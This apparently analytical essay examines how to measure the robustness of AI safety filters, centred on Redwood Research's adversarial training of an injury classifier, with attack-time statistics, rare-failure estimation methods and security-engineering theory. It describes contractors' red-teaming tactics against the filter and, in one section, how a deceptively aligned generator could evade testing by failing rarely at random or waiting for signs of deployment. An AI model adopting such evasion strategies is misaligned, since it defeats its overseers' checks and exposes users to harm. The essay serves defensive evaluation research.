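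These intervals may still be too narrow. If one contractor finds a trick and uses it thirty times, the successes are not independent, and the thirty snippets provide little more information than one. Resampling contractors instead of snippets would account for this, but resampling cannot account for chance variation in training the four models.

The abstract on the conference proceedings' website is misleading. In it, Ziegler and colleagues describe adversarial training as "tripling the time to find adversarial examples without tools". In the paper itself, including its own abstract, they report an increase from 20 to 44 minutes, a factor of 2.2. A tripling would have required 60 minutes, which is within the interval, but 2.2 is the figure to use because it is what they measured.

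### How much the tool helped

With the tool, contractors were about 1.5 times as fast against the baseline (20 minutes down to 13) and about 1.7 times as fast against the final classifier (44 down to 26). Before the comparison, Ziegler had estimated that the tool made them something like ten times as fast, while noting that the team had not measured this rigorously.

Ziegler, who comments on the forum LessWrong as dmz, later gave the result of the comparison as roughly a factor of two "for the weak adversarial examples". He added that the tool seemed to help the researchers much more when they looked for severe failures. Redwood Research made the same guess in its retrospective on the project, because part of one severe example had needed several passes of replacing many of its words, which would have been very laborious by hand. This is plausible, but the team didn't time anyone looking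 for severe failures without the tool. The contractors also found their work significantly more frustrating without it.

Even at 1.5 to 1.7 times, the tool's effect is almost as large as that of all the adversarial training. An unaided contractor needed 20 minutes to beat the baseline, and a contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to beat the final classifier. Three rounds of training therefore added only six minutes if the attacker gained the tool over the same period. A developer who compared the difficulty of two filters without checking that the attackers had the same tools could easily mistake better tools for a weaker filter, or the reverse.

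A published attack time applies only to the tools the attackers had. The 44-minute figure described people who did everything by hand, and it was out of date as soon as they had the tool. Nothing in the experiment suggests that this tool was the best possible. Redwood Research thought many improvements were possible, such as filling in longer phrases automatically, and had not tested which of the tool's features helped.

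### Do attacks on one version work on another?

Minutes per success doesn't show whether a filter has fewer weaknesses or just different ones. Adversarial training could in principle fix the errors attackers have found and create new ones elsewhere. If so, contractors might take longer only because they have to start their search again, and the filter's advantage would disappear after they had enough practice.

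To check this, the team grouped the contractors' successful snippets by the classifier they were written to fool, then ran all four classifiers on each of the four groups. Each classifier necessarily misses every snippet in its own group, so only the other twelve combinations are informative.

On each collection, later classifiers generally missed fewer injuries than earlier ones. The final classifier blocked most of the snippets that had fooled its predecessors. Snippets written to fool the final classifier worked nearly as well on all the earlier ones. The team concluded that the final classifier's weaknesses had mostly been there from the start and that adversarial training had introduced few new ones.

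That is good evidence that training does not merely move the errors around, but weaker evidence about how many errors remain. The collections contain only what these contractors thought of, and if several contractors relied on the same few tactics, a whole collection may represent a handful of weaknesses. A new error that none of their tactics touched would not appear in any of the twelve combinations.

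An attacker who prepared in advance by storing up successful attacks on the baseline would find most of them useless against the final classifier. But an attacker with access only to the final classifier could use attacks developed on it against any earlier version still in service.

### The next success and the first one

Total time divided by total successes gives the average time between successes for people who keep attacking the same filter, which can be very different from the time a new attacker needs to succeed once.

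Suppose one filter has a single weakness that takes an hour to discover, after which each new variation takes five minutes. In a six-hour day, an attacker finds 61 adversarial examples, at just under six minutes each. Another filter has no such weakness, and every success takes 12 minutes, so the attacker finds 30 in the same day. Measured by minutes per success, the first filter is about half as difficult as the second, but an attacker who needs only one success will take five times as long to beat the first.

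In a high-stakes setting, the time to the first success matters more than the average time per success. The average is better suited to collecting adversarial examples as training data, because it reflects how much work each one takes. The Redwood team also wanted the tool for that purpose.

According to Redwood Research, many contractors found simple tactics that worked while collecting training data and used them repeatedly. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting tool-assisted snippets, so a tactic could stay useful for a long time. In the timed evaluation, the classifiers did not change at all. A contractor who found a working tactic on the first day with a classifier could keep using it whenever they worked with that classifier, and would probably have tried it on the others too.

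Redwood Research thought in retrospect that it should have collected adversarial examples in many small batches and retrained the classifier after each. The classifier might then have quickly learned to block the known tactics, and contractors would have had to look for others. If this were done during an evaluation, the minutes would measure how long it takes to find a new kind of failure after the developer has fixed all the known ones. That is closer to what an attacker faces when the developer monitors the system and responds. The figure would probably be higher than 26 minutes, but the size of the increase can't be estimated from this experiment.

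The reuse of tactics doesn't necessarily invalidate the comparison between classifiers, because contractors could reuse tactics against all four and the later classifiers still took longer to beat. But it does make the absolute times hard to interpret. We can't conclude that somebody who had never seen the final classifier would beat it in 26 minutes, since the contractors had days of practice, or that they would need much longer, since some contractors may have succeeded almost at once.

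### Mild injuries

A count of successes also treats all injuries alike, so a bruise that the text barely implies counts as much as an explicit death. The contractors were told to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious. The easiest way to do this is to make the injury as faint as the rules allow, and Redwood Research did not blame the contractors for doing so.

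In an example the organisation considered typical, a woman has just killed someone, and her companion says she made hard work of it. She answers that it looked so easy when he did it the day before. Her reply implies that he cut another person's throat, but a reader could miss that.

A misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labellers made this worse. People labelling the training data could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", but the ordinary test set was mistakenly given no "Unsure" option, and the team then dropped it for the adversarial test snippets to be consistent. Ziegler and colleagues report that labellers, who now had to choose, answered "Yes" for many borderline snippets. Each of these counted as a success, which reduced the minutes per success. Getting a snippet that any reader would recognise as injurious past the filter therefore took longer than the published figures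 suggest, at least for these contractors.

The team tried to find out whether the successes became milder as the classifiers improved. One researcher rated ten snippets for each classifier on a scale from 1, not injurious, to 10, a specific injury of the greatest severity. The rating combined how bad the injury was with how likely it was that there was one. The researcher did not know which classifier a snippet had fooled. The averages were:

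| Classifier | Average severity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.0 | ± 1.1 |
| With handwritten attacks | 6.3 | ± 1.3 |
| With paraphrases | 5.5 | ± 1.1 |
| With tool-assisted rewrites (final) | 4.6 | ± 1.1 |

The averages fall after the first round, but with ten snippets each they are very uncertain. The baseline and the final classifier differ by 1.4 points, with a 95% uncertainty of about 1.6 points either way, so chance could explain the difference. The team described the later successes as only "somewhat less" egregious, which is about as much as the data support. They had only one rater, so it is unknown whether someone else would have given similar scores.

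A sample of ten is a particularly poor guide to the worst case. The most severe snippet in the final classifier's sample has a woman who has just died meet her mother in the afterlife and then see her father there, which suggests that he is dead too. A reader who saw only this sample might conclude that the final classifier accepted only oblique hints.

The classifier also accepted much worse snippets. After the paper was published, co-author Nate Thomas used the same tool to write one in which a man's eyes explode and, in the final sentence, he "died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, well below the threshold. Redwood Research reported that writing it took about 40 minutes. An updated version of the paper contains an almost identical snippet, in which the man's heart explodes, and which a researcher reportedly found after about an hour of attempts.

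An expert with the tool needed between 40 minutes and an hour to find an unmistakable failure, while the contractors averaged 26 minutes for mostly mild ones. One success by one person is too little evidence to conclude that severe failures are only about twice as hard to find. If severe failures came at a steady rate, one success after 40 minutes would be compatible with an average of anything from 11 minutes to 26 hours. The example does show that such failures existed and that somebody could find one within an hour, which was enough to establish that the filter had missed its goal of never letting an injury through.

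Thomas could write the completion by hand as well as the opening, but so could the contractors, so this doesn't explain why he found a worse failure. He probably found it because he was looking for one. The contractors' instructions rewarded low scores but not severity. Redwood Research thought that paying for severe failures, and providing better tools for finding them, would have given the team a better chance of training the worst failures away.

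### Whether a doubling was worth having

The team announced its results in a blog post in May 2022, before it had timed anyone without the tool. A commenter replied that the project seemed not to have achieved what mattered most. He had hoped the time needed to find a failure would increase by many orders of magnitude, so that a person without tools could not find one at all and even a person with very good tools would find it extremely difficult. The time had instead doubled, from 13 minutes to 26. He granted that repeated doublings could eventually guarantee safety, but said the first was probably much easier to achieve than later ones would be.

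The time a contractor with the tool needed for one success would have to double about twelve more times, starting from 26 minutes, to reach 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. That might be feasible if each doubling needed another round of data collection of the same size. If each doubling needed twice as much data as the last, the twelfth would need about 2,000 times as much as the first.

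Ziegler agreed that he had hoped for more and that there was a long way to go, but he considered the classifier quite robust in absolute terms, at least compared with ordinary machine learning models, most of which are trivial to break. He guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear failure, though nobody had tried this on the final classifier. Thomas's 40 minutes don't refute the guess, because he had the tool, but they make the absolute robustness look less impressive, since an attacker can build a tool too.

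He also thought that the team had made more progress on attack than on defence. At the time, he believed the tool made attackers about ten times as fast, whereas the training only made them take about twice as long. The later experiment found that the tool made them less than twice as fast, so its effect was no longer much larger than that of the training.

His other argument was that the classifier was too small to learn much from the roughly 4,900 snippets the team collected with the tool. Bigger models learn more from each example. They also cost much more to train, so a developer could spend far more on adversarial examples without raising the total cost much. If he is right, the doubling reflects the small model and small dataset more than it reflects adversarial training. The experiment can't settle this, because the team tried only one size of classifier.

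The disagreement is partly about what the result was supposed to show. The experiment succeeded as a test of whether adversarial training has any effect. Attacks took longer both with the tool and without it, by more than chance in the contractors' results can explain. The classifier also did no worse on ordinary text, where its failure rate after filtering was already about 0.003%. But doubling the attack time from 13 minutes is very little progress towards a filter that people can't beat.

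### Recognising the attack instead of the injury

In September 2022, Redwood Research published its retrospective and largely accepted the criticism. The project had fallen well short of its original aim. Redwood now thought the tone of its first post had been "too positive", and said it regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had accomplished. It also did not think the project showed that adversarial training fails, because mistakes in the team's approach could have caused the poor result.

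The retrospective also gave a reason to doubt the doubling. The team suspected that much of the gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Snippets that people have edited word by word to lower a score tend to read strangely, and a classifier trained on thousands of them can learn to flag that style without getting any better at detecting injuries. Contractors would then take longer because they would have to make their snippets look more natural, but an attacker with another style would find the filter as easy to beat as before.

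The strict threshold makes it easier to block snippets that used to get through. The final filter blocked anything that scored above 0.18%, so the classifier only has to raise a snippet's score slightly, say from 0.1% to 0.5%, to block it. The score doesn't have to be high enough to mean that the snippet probably contains an injury.

A follow-up test suggests that this is roughly what happened. Redwood Research ran the classifier on tool-assisted snippets that it had not trained on, using an ordinary threshold of 50% instead of the strict one. The classifier classified more than 99% of them as harmless, although labellers had found injuries in about two thirds. So even after training on thousands of similar examples, it did not learn to identify the injuries with any confidence. The attacks became harder because of a small shift in very low scores.

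The classifier might have become slightly better at detecting faint injuries rather than responding to style, since that would also produce a small shift. The results without the tool slightly favour that explanation, because contractors who wrote everything by hand left no traces of the tool's suggestions and still took 2.2 times as long to beat the final classifier. But the training data also included contractors' handwritten attacks, so the classifier could have learned to recognise their habits too.

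A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Contractors would use the tool to edit harmless snippets in the same style, and the team would compare how many the baseline and the final classifier blocked. If the final classifier blocked many more, it would be reacting to the style. If it blocked about as many harmless snippets as the baseline but caught more injurious ones, it would have learned something about injuries. The team could also time both versions against attackers who have different tools and habits and whose work the classifier has never seen.

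Redwood Research expected more rounds of training to help with the problem. Once the classifier blocks everything that looks like an attack, contractors can only succeed with snippets that look like ordinary fiction, and training on those should teach it about injuries in general. This works only as long as the attackers keep finding such snippets. If they run out of ideas while the classifier still relies on their style, the minutes per success will rise steeply even though the filter remains weak against everyone else.

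## Why rare random failures do not imply a difficult attack

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to beat the injury filter, but did not measurably change how often the filter failed on ordinary stories. Those failures were already very rare. GPT-Neo introduced an injury in about 2.4% of its continuations of random fan fiction. The baseline filter reduced this to about 0.003%, or one sentence in 33,000, but a contractor with the tool could still beat it in 13 minutes.

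These results don't conflict. The failure rate after filtering is the average rate at which the generator and filter together still emit harmful text on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can search for unusual inputs. Suppose a filter is perfect except that it accepts every sentence in which a lighthouse keeper is injured. If one snippet in 100,000 is about a lighthouse keeper, and injuries are as common in those snippets as in others, the system fails about once in four million sentences, but anyone who has discovered the flaw can beat it every time.

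The failure rate limits how difficult an attack can be, because an attacker who can use the generator and recognise an injury can always keep sampling until the classifier accepts a sentence that contains one. At a failure rate of 0.003%, this takes about 33,000 accepted sentences on average. Random failures must therefore be rare for an attack to be difficult, but their rarity doesn't guarantee that it is.

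### Counting failures after filtering

To measure the failure rate, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new snippets from random stories, without selecting for violence. Two people labelled each snippet, and a third settled disagreements. The labellers found 2,447 injuries, and each of the four classifiers missed two or three of them.

The finished system draws again after every rejection, so its failure rate can differ from the number of misses divided by the number of snippets that the classifier accepted. Ziegler said on AXRP that a violent prompt may need 20 draws. The classifiers rejected about 25% of random snippets but 50–60% of the completions that the system proposed while running, because the prompts with the most rejections also used the most draws.

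Suppose half of all prompts are calm and half are violent. On calm prompts, the filter accepts 90% of completions, and none of the accepted ones is injurious. On violent prompts, it accepts 10%, and one in ten of those is injurious. The test set has 1,000 prompts of each type, with one completion per prompt.

| | Calm prompts | Violent prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted completions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
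| Accepted and injurious | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Weight of each accepted completion | 1/0.9 | 1/0.1 | |
| Weighted accepted completions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Weighted accepted and injurious | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Among the accepted test completions, 10 in 1,000 are bad, which gives a naive failure rate of 1%. The true failure rate of the deployed system is 5%, because it keeps drawing until it has an answer for every prompt. Half of the prompts are violent, so half of its outputs continue violent prompts, and a tenth of those are injurious. The naive rate is too low because only a tenth of the accepted test completions continue violent prompts.

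The weights in the table correct this. Let *P*(*x*) be how common a prompt *x* is, *a*(*x*) the share of its completions that the classifier accepts, and *b*(*x*) the share that are both accepted and injurious. If the system draws until something passes, its output for *x* is injurious with probability *b*(*x*)/*a*(*x*), and the failure rate is

*F* = Σ *P*(*x*) *b*(*x*)/*a*(*x*).

A test set with one completion per prompt contains accepted injuries in proportion to *P*(*x*) *b*(*x*), without the division by *a*(*x*). Giving each accepted completion the weight *w*(*x*) = 1/*a*(*x*) puts the division back. The estimate is then

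*F* ≈ (sum of *w* over accepted injurious completions) / (sum of *w* over all accepted completions).

As printed, the paper's formula sums over the whole test set, which would count injuries that the filter blocked. It makes sense only if the sums run over accepted completions.

The team estimated *a*(*x*) by generating 100 more completions for a prompt and counting how many the classifier accepted. The resulting weights ranged from 1 to 100. The estimate is slightly biased, partly because the real system stops after 100 draws and partly because 100 completions may be too few to estimate a very low acceptance rate.

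This method also reduced labelling, because the team could simulate all four filters with one set of labelled, unfiltered snippets. Labelling each filter's output separately would have taken four times as many labels. Ziegler admitted that the method was partly a fix, because the team had already collected the data when it realised that the simple calculation was wrong.

### Two misses or three

The estimates for the four classifiers were:

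| Classifier | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Failure rate after filtering | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0.0030% | 0 to 0.0070% |
| With handwritten attacks | 3 | 0.0049% | 0 to 0.0100% |
| With paraphrases | 2 | 0.0034% | 0 to 0.0080% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites (final) | 2 | 0.0022% | 0 to 0.0056% |

The differences mean very little, since a single snippet separates the best classifier from the worst. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that the intervals are probably too narrow, because the test set may have missed a few failures with high weights. The weights of all the accepted snippets add up to roughly 100,000, so one more failure with a weight of 50 would have raised the final classifier's estimate from about 0.002% to about 0.05%. Bootstrapping can't account for this, because it only resamples the failures that the team found.

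Labelling mistakes could matter as much as chance, because the estimate is based on only two or three snippets. If both labellers had missed the injury in three more accepted snippets, the real rate would be more than twice the estimate.

This test therefore does not rule out an effect of adversarial training on ordinary failures, because it would probably have missed a halving. To have a good chance of detecting a halving on separate samples, the team would have needed about 45 misses from the baseline, and so would have had to label over two million snippets (somewhat fewer if both classifiers were tested on the same ones). The timed attacks could detect a doubling because contractors produced a new failure every 13 to 26 minutes.

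The team also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where each misses many more injuries, and again saw no meaningful difference, which is slightly better evidence that the effect was small. This result is not very surprising, because the adversarial snippets were quite unlike random fan fiction. Nearly all of the improvement from 2.4% to 0.003% came from a strict threshold on the baseline classifier, before any adversarial training.

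### What a failure costs to find

When the team announced its results, it compared the costs of two ways to find a failure of the baseline filter. At a failure rate of 0.003%, people would have to label about 30,000 random outputs to find one injury, which would cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool found one in 13 minutes for about $8, or about a thousandth of the cost.

The team used this comparison to show how strong the tool was. A reader objected that it was unfair, because people trying to fool the filter without the tool would also find failures far more often than random sampling does. The fair baseline was therefore an unaided person searching on purpose. The team agreed, and the later experiment put that baseline at 20 minutes, or about $12 at the same hourly pay.

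The tool accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and deliberate search for a factor of about 800. The thousandfold difference is therefore good evidence that the two measures of reliability differ widely, but not that the tool is effective. Someone who knows what an injury is and can see the classifier's score can do hundreds of times better than chance without special tools.

Adversarial training hardly narrowed the gap. For the final classifier, finding a random failure would cost about $15,000 at the estimated rate of 0.0022%, while an attack with the tool would cost about $16. The $15,000 figure is very uncertain, but even if it were ten times too high, an attack would still be much cheaper. The two kinds of failure may differ in severity, though. Many of the contractors' successes were barely injuries, and a comparison restricted to clear injuries might give a different cost ratio.

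### Failing at random or waiting for a signal

Filan asked Ziegler how to weigh the two measures against each other. Ziegler replied that they correspond "very loosely" to two strategies a deceptively aligned generator could use.

Such a generator could misbehave only after a striking change makes it clear that it has been deployed. The change doesn't occur in random testing, but attackers who may write anything can at least try to create unusual situations and see whether the filter still works in them.

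If the generator can't tell testing from deployment, it could instead misbehave at random, but so rarely that it will probably get through testing without a failure. Suppose it tries to cause harm once in a million outputs. A test of 100,000 outputs then has about a 90% chance of containing no attempts, while a deployment of 100 million outputs would contain about 100 attempts. A developer would need a test about as large as the deployment to rule this out by sampling.

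A low failure rate on ordinary text is also not enough even against a generator that picks its moments at random, because the generator can still word each attempt carefully. The filter missed about one in a thousand of the injuries that GPT-Neo wrote without trying to hide them, and there is no reason to expect such a low rate for injuries that a capable generator has disguised. How many of the hundred attempts would get through depends on how well the filter detects deliberate attacks.

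### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Ziegler and colleagues called for better ways than random sampling to measure very low failure rates. Researchers have since developed several for language models, mostly for models without a separate filter.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from near-failures. Even if a model refuses a query when tested, it may still give a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. The paper calls the chance that a query produces the behaviour in question its elicitation probability, *p*. The riskiest query in a large deployment will usually have a higher *p* than the riskiest query in a small test. The paper converts each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), and finds that the highest score rises by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

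Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.06% and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1.1%. Their scores are about −2.0 and −1.5. Extending a line through these points gives scores of −1.0 for 10,000 queries and −0.5 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 7% and 19%. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest scores in the test.

They tried this on Claude models, with queries another model wrote to draw out dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would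 succeed more than half the time.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such a forecast is still useful when a test finds no failures. The forecasts also assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust their queries in response to the model's answers, as the contractors did with the injury filter.

Another approach makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that checking one answer per question can miss many failures. They put 313 harmful questions to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 answers to each question,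 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes matter with this many draws. If a judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of the questions even if no answer were harmful.

To avoid drawing 10,000 answers, they used importance sampling. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the copy. For example, if a fifth of the copy's answers are harmful and each of these is 2,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original, the original's rate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples, the copy would give about a hundred harmful answers, while the original would give none about 95% of the time.

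Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method needs a copy that can produce every kind of harmful answer the original can. If the copy almost never produces one of these kinds, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

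In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the altered copy. They periodically shift the sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

Ziegler and colleagues had suggested a related technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one text in ten passes a first mark, one in ten of those passes a stricter mark, and one in ten of those passes the strictest, the overall probability is one in a thousand, and it can be estimated without waiting for a one-in-a-thousand event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a method of this kind to language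 models. It also makes the point that finding one failure doesn't tell you how probable failures are, which is the converse of the point about the injury filter.

### Using these methods on a filter

For a filtered system, the rare event is a harmful text that the filter accepts. The filter's score suits splitting well because it is available for every text, but somebody still has to decide which texts are harmful. An automatic judge can do this only if it is more reliable than the filter. A judge too slow to serve as the filter can still check a hundred thousand texts in a test.

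Importance sampling could also yield more information per human label. Only 2.4% of the snippets in the Redwood test set were injurious, so nearly all the labels were for harmless text. If an altered generator had written injuries half the time, 100,000 labels would have covered about 50,000 injuries. A classifier with the baseline's miss rate would have missed about 40 of them instead of two, which is nearly enough to detect a halving of that rate.

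That calculation is optimistic because it assumes the altered generator would write the same sorts of injuries. If it mostly wrote stabbings and explosions, the filter would catch almost all of them. The faint injuries the filter tends to miss would still be rare in the sample. The few that appeared would have very large weights, so the estimate would again depend on two or three snippets.

Better estimates of this kind would help a developer detect a generator that fails at random and tell whether a new filter is better than the old one on ordinary text. They would not replace timed attacks, because even a precisely measured failure rate applies to the mix of inputs in the test, and an attacker chooses the wording. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question, even with no intention of attacking the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

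## Success as a function of time, attempts and computation

Timed attacks yield an average, such as the 13 or 26 minutes that contractors needed to beat the injury filter. A developer also needs to know how likely an attacker is to succeed with the time, queries or computing power available. If *b* is that attack budget, *S*(*b*) is the chance that a given kind of attacker gets at least one harmful text accepted within it. *S*(*b*) never falls as the budget grows, but it may rise quickly or slowly, and it may level off well below 100%.

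Most published difficulty figures summarize this curve with a single number. The attack success rate is the curve's height at one budget. For example, if 30 of 100 attackers succeed within 40 hours, *S*(40 hours) is about 30%. An average time or number of attempts indicates roughly when successes tend to occur. We can't work out the rest of the curve from either number unless we know something about its shape.

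### A constant rate of success

The simplest assumption is that every minute of attack has the same small chance of success, however long the attacker has already been trying. Let *D* be the mean effort that a success takes, and divide the budget into *n* short stretches. The chance of success in each stretch is about *b*/(*nD*), so the attacker fails in all of them with probability (1 − *b*/(*nD*))ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches exp(−*b*/*D*), which gives

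*S*(*b*) = 1 − exp(−*b*/*D*).

An attacker who is prepared to spend exactly the mean effort therefore succeeds 63% of the time. For the injury filter before and after adversarial training, the formula gives these chances:

| Time available | *D* = 13 minutes | *D* = 26 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 54% | 32% |
| 30 minutes | 90% | 68% |
| 3 hours | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

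Doubling *D* halves the chance of success for an attacker who has one minute but barely changes it for one who has an afternoon. Limiting an attacker with three hours to a 1% chance would require a *D* of about 300 hours, nearly 700 times that of the final classifier.

### When no attack succeeds

If testers spend *T* hours in total without a success, they can't calculate an average, but they can still put a lower bound on *D*. If successes occur at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is exp(−*T*/*D*), which is below 5% when *T*/*D* is greater than ln 20, or about 3. The 95% lower bound on *D* is therefore about *T*/3. For example, 3,000 hours without a success gives a lower bound of about 1,000 hours on the mean effort. A single success in those 3,000 hours would have lowered the bound to about 630. Similarly, after *n* attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the chance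 of success per attempt is about 3/*n*.

A bound of 1,000 hours still allows a high chance of success when there are many attackers. If *D* is exactly 1,000 hours, one attacker with 40 hours has a 4% chance of success, but a hundred such attackers have a 98% chance that at least one of them succeeds. To be 95% confident that all attackers together have at most a 1% chance of success, the testers would have to spend about 300 times as many hours as those attackers will spend in total.

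The bound also depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. A hundred people who work for 30 hours each and one person who works for 3,000 hours give the same *T*, but the hundred people provide no direct evidence about what happens after the first 30 hours. If it takes 50 hours to learn a filter well enough to beat it, all hundred will fail and the formula will still give a lower bound of 1,000 hours.

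### From work factor to effort to breach

Security engineers considered the difficulty of attacks long before safety classifiers existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the principle that a designer should compare the work factor, which is the effort needed to get around a protection mechanism, with the resources of a potential attacker. They thought the principle applied only imperfectly to computers.

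The work factor suits passwords because we can calculate it easily by counting the possibilities. There are 456,976 four-letter passwords in lower case. Somebody who types one every ten seconds needs up to 53 days without a break, while a program that tries a million per second needs less than half a second. Nobody can list the texts that a safety classifier wrongly accepts, so its work factor has to come from experiments. Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that security is a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because designers have to show that they have anticipated every possible threat.

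*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposes treating a security breach like a failure in reliability engineering, where engineers estimate how long a machine or program will run before it fails. It replaces running time with the attacker's effort, because a system that nobody attacks can go without a breach indefinitely. Effort may combine hours, money, skill and practice on some other system. One of the paper's examples is a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size and hardly at all on how long it takes to offer.

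Littlewood and colleagues write *E* for the effort that the next breach takes and define the security function *R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*), the chance that the system withstands effort *e*, so *S*(*b*) = 1 − *R*(*b*). The owner of a system would often rather know the chance of a breach during its lifetime, which also depends on how much effort attackers spend in that time. Littlewood and colleagues left that question aside and studied only how breaches depend on effort. A developer who measures *S*(*b*) by red-teaming can't answer it either, because testing the filter doesn't measure how many attackers will come or how persistent they will be.

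Littlewood and colleagues called their work tentative and wanted experiments. They advised starting with systems of modest security, because only those would suffer enough breaches to study. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) followed up with two experiments on measuring attackers' effort and the resulting reward.

### When the rate changes

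The 1993 paper also defines a hazard rate, *h*(*e*) = *f*(*e*)/*R*(*e*), where *f* is the probability density of *E*. This is the rate of success at effort *e* among attackers who have not yet succeeded. The exponential formula is the special case in which *h* always equals 1/*D*. A constant hazard rate is often a good approximation for software that fails by accident, because the chance of failure doesn't drift over time and successive inputs depend little on one another. It is much less clear that it holds for attackers, who choose each attempt based on the last one.

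In one of the paper's examples, an attacker tries *n* possible passwords in random order without repeats. After *m* failures, the next guess works with probability 1/(*n* − *m*). With 100 passwords, that is 1% for the first guess, 2% after 50 failures and 100% after 99. Each failure rules out a password, which is useful enough that the attacker could even sell the list of failures. The hazard rate rises for the same reason when red-teamers learn from each rejection what the filter reacts to.

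The rate can also fall, because attackers tend to begin with their best ideas. Littlewood and colleagues expected attackers to drop a line of attack once it seemed exhausted. They also expected attackers to raise the rate again by inventing methods that neither attacker nor owner had imagined at the start.

Reused tactics cause a different problem because they affect the successes after the first. Some weaknesses allow many further breaches with little effort, so breaches come in clusters. Littlewood and colleagues count only the first breach from each weakness when they define *E*, but the injury filter's times include every success. In the earlier example of a weakness that takes an hour to discover, the average was about six minutes per success. Putting *D* = 6 minutes into the formula gives a newcomer a 99% chance of success within half an hour, when the true chance is zero.

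### Discovery time and effort per success

Suppose 100 attackers have 40 hours each, and four of them succeed, with a mean discovery time of 27 hours. Those four worked 108 hours and the other 96 worked 3,840, so the test took 3,948 hours, or 987 hours of effort per success.

Discovery time excludes attackers who failed. In this test, it could not have exceeded 40 hours, however good the filter was. If a better filter had let only one attacker succeed, again after 27 hours, the discovery time would have stayed the same, but the effort per success would have risen to 3,987 hours.

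If the success rate is constant, effort per success is the right estimate of *D*. With *D* at 987 hours, the formula predicts that 4% of attackers succeed within 40 hours, which matches the observed 4 of 100. With *D* at 27 hours, about 77 of the 100 would have succeeded. Because there were only four successes, the 95% interval for *D* is wide, from about 390 to 3,600 hours.

How an attacker with 400 hours would fare depends on why only four succeeded. At least three explanations fit the result:

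| Explanation | Success within 40 hours | Success within 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers have the same constant rate | 4% | 33% |
| Four have a skill that the other 96 never acquire | 4% | 4% |
| All are learning, and most would succeed in a second 40 hours | 4% | nearly 100% |

If successes came at a constant rate, those within a 40-hour limit would take about 20 hours on average. The observed average of 27 hours hints at learning, but with only four successes the difference could easily be chance. If unequal skill is the explanation, the 987-hour figure doesn't describe any individual attacker, because a few people need about 27 hours and the rest would never succeed. The filter would then be weak against any organisation that can recognise and hire people with the necessary skill.

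Attackers who give up make the estimate harder to interpret. If the 96 had each left after 10 hours, the total would be 1,068 hours, or 267 per success, against the same filter. That figure is accurate only if the people who left would have done as well in later hours as the people who stayed. It is too low if they left because they had run out of ideas, since further hours from them would have produced little, and too high if the most skilled left for better-paid work.

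### Counting attempts

Attempts are easier to compare between people and programs than hours are. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's researchers used attempts as a measure. They varied inference compute, the amount of computation a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Forty red-teamers tried to make o1-preview, an early reasoning model, violate its content policies at five levels of inference compute. The levels came in random order, and the red-teamers did not know which one they were facing. They continued at each level until they had 20 working prompts, and the researchers then tried each of these on the other four levels.

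| Level of inference compute | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of the 80 prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

If all attempts at a level had the same chance of success, that chance fell from about 9% at the lowest level to about 4% at the highest. With 20 successes per level, each average is uncertain by roughly 40% either way, so the middle three levels are indistinguishable. The ratio of 2.1 between the highest and lowest levels could be from about 1.1 to 3.8. As with the injury filter, the improvement helps mainly against attackers who give up early. An attacker making ten attempts would succeed at least once 61% of the time at the lowest level and 36% at the highest, but one making a hundred would succeed at least 98% of the time at either.

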